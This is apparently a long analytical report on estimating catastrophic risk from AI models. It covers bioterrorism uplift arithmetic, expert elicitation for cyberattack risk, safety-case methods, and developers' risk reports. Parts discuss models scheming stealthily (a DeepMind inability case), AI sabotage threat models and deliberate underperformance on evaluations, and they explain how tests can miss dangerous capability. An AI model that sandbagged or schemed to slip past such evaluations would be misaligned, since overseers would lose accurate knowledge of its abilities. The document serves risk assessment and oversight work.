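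### Checking the arithmetic

The published table gives enough detail for readers to repeat the calculation by hand. Among people with laboratory PhDs, 150,000 × 20% × 67% leaves 20,100 who could make a virus and get past the obstacles. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, the annual chance that one of them tries is about 0.6%. A fifth of those attempts would become epidemics, so this group adds 0.12 percentage points to the annual risk.

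In the AI scenario, Righetti raises laboratory success to 40% for PhDs, 11% for STEM graduates and 1% for others, and doubles the radicalisation rate for everyone without a PhD.

| Group | Capable people, without AI | Annual chance of an epidemic | Capable people, with AI | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 20,100 | 0.12% | 40,200 | 0.24% |
| STEM graduates | 66,000 | 0.04% | 726,000 | 0.87% |
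| Others | 66,000 | 0.01% | 660,000 | 0.26% |
| Total | 152,100 | 0.17% | 1,426,200 | 1.38% |

Without AI, PhDs make up 13% of the capable people but account for 70% of the risk. With AI, STEM graduates account for 63% of the risk, mainly because there are so many of them.

One row of the published table mislabels the 67% and 33% as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". In the section where Righetti derives these figures, they are success rates, and PhDs get the higher one because they should cope better with the obstacles. A reader who took the label literally would get 0.17% without AI and 2.4% with it. Only the second figure would differ from the published result, because the first matches by coincidence.

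The estimate also has smaller inconsistencies. The operational success rate for people without PhDs is 33% in the summary table, 26% in the results tables and 50% in the discussion of STEM graduates. Using 26% gives annual risks of 0.16% and 1.14%, and using 50% gives 0.20% and 2.0%. The 20% chance of escalation is given as the product of 40%, 50% and 80%, which is actually 16%. Correcting this would lower every result by a fifth. These differences are small compared with an interval of 0.15% to 13%, but they show that the second digit of the results is unreliable.

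The headline figures, 0.15% and 1.05% before rounding, are lower than the hand-calculated 0.17% and 1.38%. The choice between 33% and 26% explains about half the gap without AI and three-quarters of it with AI. The rest arises because the headline figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation, whereas the hand calculation multiplies single best guesses. The simulation draws a random value for each factor from its range of plausible values, multiplies the draws, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each headline figure is the median of the results.

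The median can differ from the product of the best guesses when the ranges are lopsided. The best guess for STEM graduates' laboratory success is 1%, with an interval from 0.1% to 4%. If the values follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't fall below zero but have a long upper tail, the median is about 0.6%, so most draws are lower than the best guess in the table.

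For deaths, using the mean instead of the median is enough to change the conclusion. The headline estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is a median. Multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million deaths gives a higher figure, about 26,000 a year, because 2.5 million is close to the mean of its range (0.1 to 10 million), while the median would be 1 million. The mean is usually the better number for a decision about safeguards, because rare, very large epidemics account for much of the expected harm. If the results are roughly lognormal, their mean is about four times their median. Expected deaths would then rise from about 8,000 a year to nearly 60,000, an increase of roughly 50,000, compared with 12,000 using medians. However, the mean depends heavily on the most extreme draws, for which there is the least evidence.

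### How much depends on the trial result

Only one change in the AI scenario, the 10 extra percentage points for STEM graduates, comes directly from the laboratory trial. That change alone raises the annual risk from 0.17% to 0.57%, a third of the total increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgements that AI capable of this would also help PhDs and people without degrees, and that more people would attempt something that had become easier. These are reasonable guesses, but neither of the scenario's two tests would measure these effects.

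| Percentage points added for STEM graduates | Annual risk if nothing else changes | Annual risk with the scenario's other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% | 0.58% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.74% |
| 5 | 0.37% | 0.98% |
| 10 | 0.57% | 1.38% |
| 20 | 0.97% | 2.17% |

The top figure in the right-hand column is artificial, because nobody would keep the other changes if the trial had found no uplift. It shows that those changes alone more than triple the estimate.

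A real trial would also measure the 10-point difference imprecisely. Righetti imagines one with 100 STEM graduates, who get three months, $100,000 and access to a basic laboratory. With 50 people in each group, something like five or six would succeed in one group and one or none in the other. The 95% interval would run from about 1 to 19 points. Even with every other factor fixed, the estimated annual risk would then range from 0.21% to 0.93%. The one large laboratory trial so far found no increase in completed tasks with mid-2025 models, though its interval included increases of up to roughly 10 points.

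The trial result may also not carry over to real attackers, who might give up sooner than paid volunteers. Righetti estimates that of the people who put at least a month into such an attempt, only 32% would keep going for three months. If AI helps only those who last that long, the 10-point gain in the trial becomes about 3 points across the whole group, and the annual risk rises to 0.30% instead of 0.57%. This discount is rough, since someone who worked for a year might gain more than the trial participants did. But the published scenario applies all 10 points to everyone, which seems to overstate how much AI would help attackers.

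Raising both radicalisation and skill also increases estimated deaths by more than the two separate increases combined. In Righetti's simulations, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year when only STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their radicalisation rate rises to 1 per million. It exceeds 100,000 when both rise. An AI model that makes an attack look achievable could plausibly raise both, although some reviewers left the radicalisation rate unchanged, and one called raising it "too speculative".

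### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

Developers have benchmark scores for every model but trial results for very few. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried to estimate risk from the scores alone in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and some later worked on the ransomware model discussed earlier. Their pilot covered one step of a criminal group's attack on a large company, in which the group creates malicious software and gets it running. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI.

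The experts considered five hacking puzzles from Cybench, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI model could solve. Each expert first made an estimate alone, then discussed it with other experts and revised it. This procedure is called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a structured form of expert elicitation. The discussion is meant to let experts share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, without pushing them to agree.

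The experts estimated that models available at the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. These estimates come from very few people. Eleven experts agreed to take part, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues removed the answers of two who had misread the question.

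The experts' disagreement is more informative than their average estimates. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group settled on 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other group both said 33%, although all five had the same information about the same hypothetical model. The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solved such a hard puzzle would help them a great deal. The second thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. The discussions may have widened this split. One expert raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after talking to two colleagues who were at about 60%.

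Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and conclude that more puzzles of the same kind won't close it. They recommend uplift studies and tests that more closely resemble the real step. The experts probably disagreed in part because the question left out details. They asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time. A developer running this exercise should settle those details first. It should also vary the order of the puzzles, because some participants felt a pull to raise their estimate with each harder puzzle.

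### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this kind of exercise into a full method with six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
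3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable results, such as benchmark scores, that should move with those four factors.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the indicator rises.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The second step matters because AI can raise the risk without making any single attack more likely to succeed. Suppose there are 200 groups like the one in the extortion case. Each makes 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1.5 million. The expected loss is 200 × 10 × 0.02 × $1.5 million, or $60 million a year. Now suppose a model leads 40 more groups to join in, lets each group make 15 attempts a year, and raises the success rate to 3% and the damage per success to $1.8 million. The expected loss more than triples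 to 240 × 15 × 0.03 × $1.8 million, or about $194 million a year. The developer's four tests mainly provide evidence about the success rate, which rises only 1.5-fold.

SaferAI applied the method to the nine cyberattack scenarios introduced earlier, from amateur phishing (deceptive messages used to steal passwords or money) to espionage by leading state hackers. For the baseline, Murray and colleagues used police, government and industry data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had one expert review each scenario. The data are incomplete because attackers rarely disclose their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

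Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. Each had to make 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at five levels of benchmark difficulty. They had to give a range and a reason for each guess, then revise their guesses in a second round. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by giving the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asking for estimates from each. A human expert looked over the results for implausible numbers.

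Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that person's ranges, so that a pessimist's views aren't mixed with an optimist's. This also makes disagreement visible. If the experts in the extortion case split as they did in the pilot, half would expect the model to multiply the success rate by about 1.3 and half by about 2.3. With the other factors as above, the expected loss would be about $170 million a year using the first group's estimate and about $300 million using the second's. A developer should publish both estimates of the loss, because the average, $235 million, doesn't reflect what either group believes.

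Murray and colleagues ran the simulation for two levels of AI capability. The lower level was that of the best models in October 2025, which could complete 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Those models raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. The higher level, a model that could do every task on both benchmarks, raised losses well above those from the October 2025 models. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. By December 2026, models were taking over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened practice network, so the higher level is probably the better guide to current models.

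In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the models of October 2025 appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. This is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts had replaced some long-tailed baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so the apparent benefit may come partly from the method.

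Differences between the simulated and human experts' estimates can grow when the estimates are multiplied to calculate total risk. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 37. In the full simulation, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the totals from simulated experts may be too low, and those are the only totals available for eight of the nine scenarios.

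The human experts didn't always judge their own uncertainty well. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should usually give a wider range, unless they know something the others don't. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and their estimate's distance from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave the same answer at every level of difficulty for one factor, and another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline. A narrow range may therefore reflect an expert's temperament more than the evidence.

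### Are the numbers worth having?

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Terrorism risk specialists have argued about the same problem for years. According to Righetti, many of them favour a "semi-quantitative" approach that presents numbers alongside a written account of the threat.

The most serious objection is that experience will rarely correct an estimate of a rare event. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 98.5% if the annual risk is 0.15%, and 90% if it is 1%. Such a decade would therefore barely favour the lower figure, and it would take about 350 years without an epidemic to favour it by 20 to 1. Estimates of harm from cybercrime are much easier to check. Murray and colleagues point out in the paper on method that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, its builders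 can look for the mistake. Even then, they would have to separate the effect of AI from changes in defences, policing and reporting.

Splitting an attack into steps can also bias the estimate downwards. At each step, an expert should consider only attackers who have succeeded so far, and those attackers are more capable than average. If an expert gives the extortion group a 50% chance at each of the six steps, the attack succeeds 1.6% of the time. But if a group that gets past the first step has a 70% chance at each of the others, the attack succeeds 8.4% of the time, about five times as often. Righetti warned reviewers about this, and one still replied, "I don't know how to 'condition' the operational success on the laboratory success."

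The estimate also looks more precise than it is. A reader is likely to remember "1.05%" and forget the interval, whose top is 85 times its bottom. Rounding to "about 1%, and possibly anywhere from 0.1% to more than 10%" would help, but using the calculation mainly for comparisons would help more. Nobody knows whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 3%, but the sums above make it fairly clear that widespread help for STEM graduates would matter more than help worth the same number of percentage points for PhDs, because there are over a hundred times as many STEM graduates.

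When risk is estimated from benchmarks, the experts' estimates stop at the hardest task they considered. Once a model can do that task, the next model gets the same risk estimate however much better it is. Righetti avoids this by starting from what people achieve in a trial, but trials are too slow to run on every new model. SaferAI would have to choose harder tasks and question the experts again each time a model could do the hardest task in its benchmarks.

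These are good reasons to distrust any single number, and they apply to verbal ratings too. A panel that calls a model's help "moderate" has also made assumptions about who the attackers are, how many there are and how well the test reflects real skill, but readers can't see them. The two groups in the pilot might both have chosen "moderate" even though one meant a third more successful attacks and the other meant more than twice as many. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that "significantly" is so vague that almost no outcome could prove a prediction that uses it wrong. The mislabelled row and the three different success rates in the bioterrorism report came to light only because its author published the inputs. A verbal rating could rest on equally serious mistakes that no outsider could find.

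A developer should therefore publish the calculation as well as the result, and mark where each input came from. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a number came from a trial, a benchmark or a guess. SaferAI's experts, for example, had to judge extortion from scores on hacking puzzles, and their estimates went into the simulation in the same form as the other inputs. For extortion, the developer has test results for part of the success rate, but none for the number of groups, the attempts they make or the damage they do.

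## Setting bounds on what the tests leave open

The developer in the extortion case has test results for only four of the six steps. To estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, it also has to make assumptions about avoiding active defenders and about extortion and payment.

### Three ways to treat an untested step

The most cautious choice is to assume that the attacker always succeeds at the untested step. This needs no research, and readers can see that the developer hasn't picked a convenient figure. Sometimes it gives a bound low enough that tests of the untested steps can wait. If the group had only one way into the network and it worked 1% of the time, the attack would succeed at most 1% of the time, whatever happened at the untested steps. But the assumption also causes false alarms. Most pathways have some untested steps, so nearly every capable model will look dangerous,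 and the estimate won't help the developer decide which models need stronger safeguards.

Expert judgement gives lower and usually more believable figures. However, it takes experts' time, and outsiders can't check the answers against any test. Experts can also disagree widely, as they did in SaferAI's pilot study, so the developer should publish each expert's range and reasons. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the example of nuclear regulators, who quantify residual risk with an explicit uncertainty analysis instead of a single best estimate.

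The developer can also stop estimating, treat the capability threshold as crossed and apply the corresponding safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This makes sense when the safeguards' drawbacks are small compared with the possible harm. But filters also block legitimate users, such as security staff testing their own networks, and the developer still doesn't know how much risk remains with the filters on. This option is mostly unavailable once the model's weights are public.

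### The extortion case: 2.5% or 41%

Suppose the tests give the success rates below, each conditional on the group having completed the earlier steps.

| Step | Tested? | Untested steps always succeed | Experts judge the untested steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. First access | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3. Movement through the network | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4. Avoiding active defenders | No | 1 | 0.2 |
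| 5. Theft or encryption of data | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6. Extortion and payment | No | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Whole attack** | | **41%** | **2.5%** |

The figures for the four tested steps multiply to 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.41. Multiplying that by the experts' figures of 0.2 and 0.3 for the two empty cells gives 0.025, so those cells account for a roughly seventeenfold range. Under the earlier assumptions of 240 groups each making 15 attempts a year and a loss of $1.8 million per success, the expected loss would be about $160 million a year at the lower figure and $2.7 billion at the higher one.

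The 2.5% is a judgement, not a bound, so the true figure could easily be higher. Experts who put the two steps at 60% and 70% would get 17%. The 30% for extortion is also close to SaferAI's estimate for a gang working without AI, so it would be too low if the model negotiated well.

The 41% is an upper bound only if the four tested values are not too low. Three of the tests are easier than the real step, which tends to make their values too high. But weak elicitation would make them too low, and the 0.6 for first access covers only break-ins through software flaws. If the group can always buy a working password, the bound rises to 68%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on what a model might do, and says that established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of the worst case.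 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether the results of chemical and biological evaluations overstate or understate the risk. A developer that publishes the 41% should therefore state the conditions under which it holds.

Assuming success on the untested steps both with and without the model can hide how much the model adds, just as omitting a step can. Suppose that without the model, the group completes the four tested steps 10% of the time and would complete the two untested ones 20% and 30% of the time. Its chance of completing all six unaided is then 0.6%, and the model could raise that chance as much as 68-fold, rather than the fourfold the assumption implies. To bound marginal risk, the developer should assume certain success on the untested steps only for the group that has the model.

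Safeguards don't narrow the range either. If filters stop nine in ten attacks, the estimates fall to 0.25% and 4.1%, which are still seventeenfold apart. A new test would narrow the range by lowering the upper bound of 41%. The bound would fall to 8% if the test showed that the group gets past defenders at most 20% of the time, or to 12% if it showed that the group collects a ransom at most 30% of the time.

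### What repeated failures rule out

Suppose the developer builds the missing exercise, with a security team on watch, and the model fails to get past the team in all 30 attempts. This doesn't show that the chance of success is zero. If the true chance is p, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

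p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

A model that fails all 30 attempts at a task might still succeed up to about 10% of the time, at 95% confidence. When every attempt fails, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Using the 10% limit for step 4 would lower the bound on the whole attack from 41% to about 4%, a large gain from 30 runs. But the limit applies only to tasks like those tested, with the same tools and effort, and only if the attempts are independent. If the developer ran ten attempts on each of three networks, and a model either can or can't beat a given network, it has only three independent observations, and the limit rises to 63%. The 10% limit is also for a single attempt, and an attacker who could make five independent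 attempts might succeed up to 39% of the time.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. By the same reasoning, after 30 failed attempts, the chance that another 30 would include a success is also about 50%. Aircraft engineers face the same problem, since it would take around 115,000 years to show by testing alone that an aircraft system fails critically less than once in a billion hours.

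Engineers get around this by starting with good reasons to trust the design. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction covering about ten times the length of the test. Bloomfield and Rushby require near-complete understanding of how a system works before anyone claims such confidence. AI developers don't understand their models nearly that well, so they have to rely more on the tests.

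The success rates measured for the tested steps have sampling error too. Suppose each of the four rates comes from 20 attempts, with 19, 12, 16 and 18 successes. The upper 95% confidence limits are then 99.7%, 78%, 93% and 98%, which multiply to 71%. Even with perfect elicitation and realistic tasks, the developer could not treat 41% as a firm upper bound.

### A chain of claims about inability

An inability argument holds that a model is too weak to cause a given harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks as a chain in which each claim rests on the next:

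1. **Objective.** Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Risk models.** The model doesn't make any of a list of attackers much more capable. In the worked example, it can't help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would.
3. **Proxy tasks.** The model can't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level on two sets of hacking puzzles, one about finding flaws and one about exploiting them.
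4. **Evaluation setups.** This holds whether the model works alone, with some human guidance, or as an assistant to a person.
5. **Results.** The scores fall below the pass mark, and the testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance.

Each link also needs a side-claim, a condition that makes the inference valid. For example, the step from risk models to puzzles requires that failure on the puzzles predicts failure in real attacks. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting this with expert opinion and with experiments on how people of different skill levels score. They assume some other side-claims, including that poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only ways a score can understate ability.

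They recommend testing the easiest attacks first, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This works if every attacker needs the same kind of help. But the extortion group already has a decent programmer and might need help with only one hard step. A model could provide that help even if it can't turn a non-expert into an apprentice.

The chain doesn't cover new kinds of attack, because nobody can write proxy tasks for an attack nobody has thought of. For these attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm could happen faster than the developer responds, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its model.

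They also avoid a numerical risk limit, because they think nobody can reliably connect test results to one yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) is more hopeful, and proposes using quantitative risk models to supply the pathways, probabilities and severity estimates that a safety case uses as evidence.

An inability argument needs only one step that the attack requires, that the attacker can't manage alone, and that the model can't help with, so the developer doesn't have to test every step. In the extortion case, the model succeeds at least 60% of the time on every tested step, so the argument would have to rely on one of the two untested steps, extortion or avoiding defenders. The developer therefore can't make an inability argument for this model yet.

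The step also has to be necessary for the harm. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would take the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that the model fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) questions whether such stealth is necessary. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders. Both incidents show that one bad change can cause severe harm without any stealth, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model would go unnoticed.

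The reviewers also judged that the stealth tests moderately support the claim that the model lacks top-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use, which is the claim the safety case depends on.

### Doubts that remain

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building a safety case and judging how much confidence it deserves. It aims for a case challenged so thoroughly that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes recording doubts, called defeaters, in the case, along with what the developer did about each one.

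*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the cyber argument in three stages. First, the developer builds the positive case, checking that each claim follows from the ones below it. Next, people inside and outside the company look for defeaters, and the developer tries to refute them or changes the system or the argument in response. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts, assesses how likely and severe the resulting harm would be, and decides whether to accept them.

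An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, however good the other evidence is. In the extortion case, "nobody has tested whether the model can avoid defenders" would be a defeater for any claim that the tests cover the attack. The developer could resolve it with a new test, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt as a residual risk. Accepting it would require an explicit assessment, which could start from the range of 2.5% to 41%.

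Google DeepMind identified several reasons its safety case might fail but still expected it to hold in the near future. The outside reviewers objected that the company neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They added that such gaps reflect the state of the field, and that they couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case in a release decision.

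Some doubts are very hard to assess. The cyber argument relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, so Barrett and colleagues asked what would follow if the monitoring were too slow. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment of that doubt, but nobody can estimate the damage from an unimagined attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society or the system could withstand such an attack, although that argument would also need evidence.

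They also had 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be true. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, which was that a model could hide its abilities even from testers who retrain it. The estimates changed little when they repeated the exercise, but consistent answers from a single model are weak evidence that they are right.

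### How small doubts add up

A safety case usually needs several claims to be true at once. If claim i has a probability dᵢ of being false, the chance that at least one claim is false can't be more than the sum of these doubts, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. So:

confidence that all the claims hold ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Five claims at 95% confidence each therefore guarantee only 75% confidence that all five are true. The figure is 77% (0.95⁵) if the claims are independent, and 95% if all five would fail in exactly the same circumstances. The bound doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. It also holds for correlated claims, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, which is useful because one weakness, such as poor elicitation, can affect several claims together.

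The same rule applies to the 71% calculated from 20 attempts at each step. It combines four limits, each with a 5% chance of being too low, so it is guaranteed to hold with only 80% confidence. To guarantee 95%, the developer would have to calculate each limit at 98.75% confidence, which would raise the 71%. Barrett and colleagues found that a small, seven-part fragment of the cyber argument needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. They doubt that anyone could achieve such confidence in claims about how people and institutions will behave.

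Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the formula for combining doubts according to how the claims relate. They no longer recommend adding up doubts in every case, because that makes nearly any long argument look hopeless. When two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, the doubts are multiplied together, so doubts of 5% and 10% leave only 0.5%. But if the developer is only 90% confident that the evidence is independent enough, overall confidence falls to about 90%. Two practice networks built by the same team probably share some mistakes, so a second network would reduce doubt by less than the multiplication suggests.

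When claims cover separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average of the confidence in each. In their example, the hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, the developer's confidence about them is 90%, 95% and 80%, and the average is 90.5%. Averaging suits accidents better than attacks. If the hazards are routes of attack, an attacker who learns that the third is poorly defended will use it more, so its weight won't stay at 10%. If the developer has to claim that all three routes are safe, the doubts of 10%, 5% and 20% add up to 35%, so it can be sure of at least 65% confidence but no more.

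Numbers for confidence can mislead, just as estimates of harm can. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted risk figures that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had serious concerns about how seals would behave in the cold. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view. The most defensible use of these numbers is to compare claims within a case and find the weakest, since the overall figure depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it.

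### How gaps delay a warning

Missing tests also affect how soon a developer notices that an AI model has become dangerous. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) represents this with a single scale of danger, which runs from 0 to 10 in its examples. Each AI model has a true level that the developer can't see, and the developer's estimate is the highest level that its tests detect. In this setup, tests can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm, so the estimate can't be above the true level.

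How far the capability shown by the tests falls short of the model's actual capability depends on the detection rate, r, which is the tests' sensitivity at each capability level. If r is constant, the average shortfall settles at about 1/r, and the chance of missing a crossed threshold is e^(−r × d), where d is how far the model has gone past the threshold.

In the first example, the threshold is at 5 and the tests are equally sensitive at every level. The weaker of two testing programmes has a just under 10% chance of still having missed the crossing when models reach level 10. A detection rate of 0.5 reproduces this, since e^(−0.5 × 5) is 8%. Bova and colleagues then suppose that the developer has few tests for dangers above level 6, so the rate drops to 0.1 there. The chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance can exceed 80%.

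Testing less at high levels also lowers the estimate of danger. With the rates above, a model at level 10 would appear on average to be at level 8 if testing were even, but at about level 5.4 if testing thinned out after level 6. In the second case, the developer would probably think the model had only just crossed the threshold.

The average delay can be misleading. If models gain one level per time step, the weaker programme detects the crossing after 1.5 steps on average with even testing, and after 1.27 steps when tests are scarce above level 6. The delay seems to improve only because the average leaves out crossings that the tests never detect, and there are four times as many of those when tests are scarce. A developer that reviews how quickly its tests caught past dangers could be misled in the same way.

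Putting all the tests above the threshold would also work poorly, because the developer would learn little as models approached it and might cut its testing budget when nothing seemed to be happening. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests of more severe dangers.

These percentages are illustrations, and real dangers don't fall on a single scale, since a model can be good at breaking into networks and poor at negotiating. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to infer a detection rate from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. Their advice still seems sound for the extortion case, where the only practice network has no security staff. The developer should build a defended version before any model can beat it. Repeated failures would then set an upper limit on step 4, and the first success would be an early warning.

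## What system cards and risk reports say about the gap

A developer knows which steps of an attack it left untested and how doubtful its estimates are. Everyone else has to rely on what it publishes, mainly the system card for each model and, at Anthropic, the periodic risk report. Readers can check whether each document describes the attacker and the harm, connects the tests to the steps of the attack, explains what the tests can't show, and states how much risk remains. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish a lot about the limits of their tests, but they are much vaguer about the remaining risk.

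### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic published its first risk report under the current policy in February 2026 and planned to issue one every three to six months. The reports also cover models that Anthropic never releases to the public. The August report, for example, discusses an internal model called Model 2, which according to Axios is one of many exploratory versions that Anthropic trains without intending to release. Between risk reports, each new model's system card explains how that model changes the latest overall assessment.

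The February report describes its attackers in some detail. For known chemical and biological weapons, they are individuals or small groups with limited resources. For novel weapons, they are moderately resourced teams, perhaps with expert members, and the damage could be far worse than that of COVID-19. A separate threat model covers sabotage by an AI model itself, where Anthropic concentrates on cases that would make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely than before. But the assessment of each threat ends in a few words:

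| Threat | February 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or other misaligned action by a model | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, but still not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold, with some uncertainty |

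"Very low but not negligible" presumably means that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, but bad enough that even a small chance matters. The summary gives no probability. A page later it calls all four risks simply "low", so the line between "low" and "very low" can't be very sharp. The AI commentator thezvi also finds no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium" in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report.

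It is also unclear which risk the phrase describes. Anthropic says it assesses both the risk its own models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. These could differ greatly. If five companies sold equally capable models, removing one company's models might barely reduce a large overall risk. The summary still has only one rating for each threat. For known weapons, that rating also covers both Opus 4.6, which has filters against weapons requests, and the weaker Sonnet 4, which has less extensive protections.

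Anthropic has at least been willing to revise these ratings. According to thezvi, the August report retrospectively changes the February rating for weapons from "very low" to "low". The change shows that Anthropic now thinks the original rating was too favourable, but not by how much.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report gives each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of attempting a novel weapon and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, the chance that someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident is 5% to 20% per decade. For one actor, these multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Thezvi reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which are ten times higher at both ends and would fit about ten such actors.

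The highest estimate, 0.2% a year, is 400 times the lowest, so the word "low" can cover very different levels of risk. A 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars or more in expected damage each year. Anthropic expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, so a 0.2% annual chance of one would mean about twice that expected damage. The estimates also seem to describe the whole threat, not just the part that Claude adds.

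thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, and objects that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps, which is what the report is supposed to assess. An actor could also try more than once. These are good objections, and readers can make them only because Anthropic published the inputs.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic calls its capability threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. CB-1, described earlier, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds.

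In its September card, Anthropic states the CB-1 finding for Mythos 5.1 in three ways. In the opening summary, it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the main findings, it says that this is difficult to establish with full confidence, but that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models that it "conservatively treated" as having them. After presenting the test results, it concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The main findings probably give the most accurate account, because Anthropic has never shown that any particular model crossed CB-1. Since May 2025, it has been unable to rule this out and has applied the safeguards to its most capable models.

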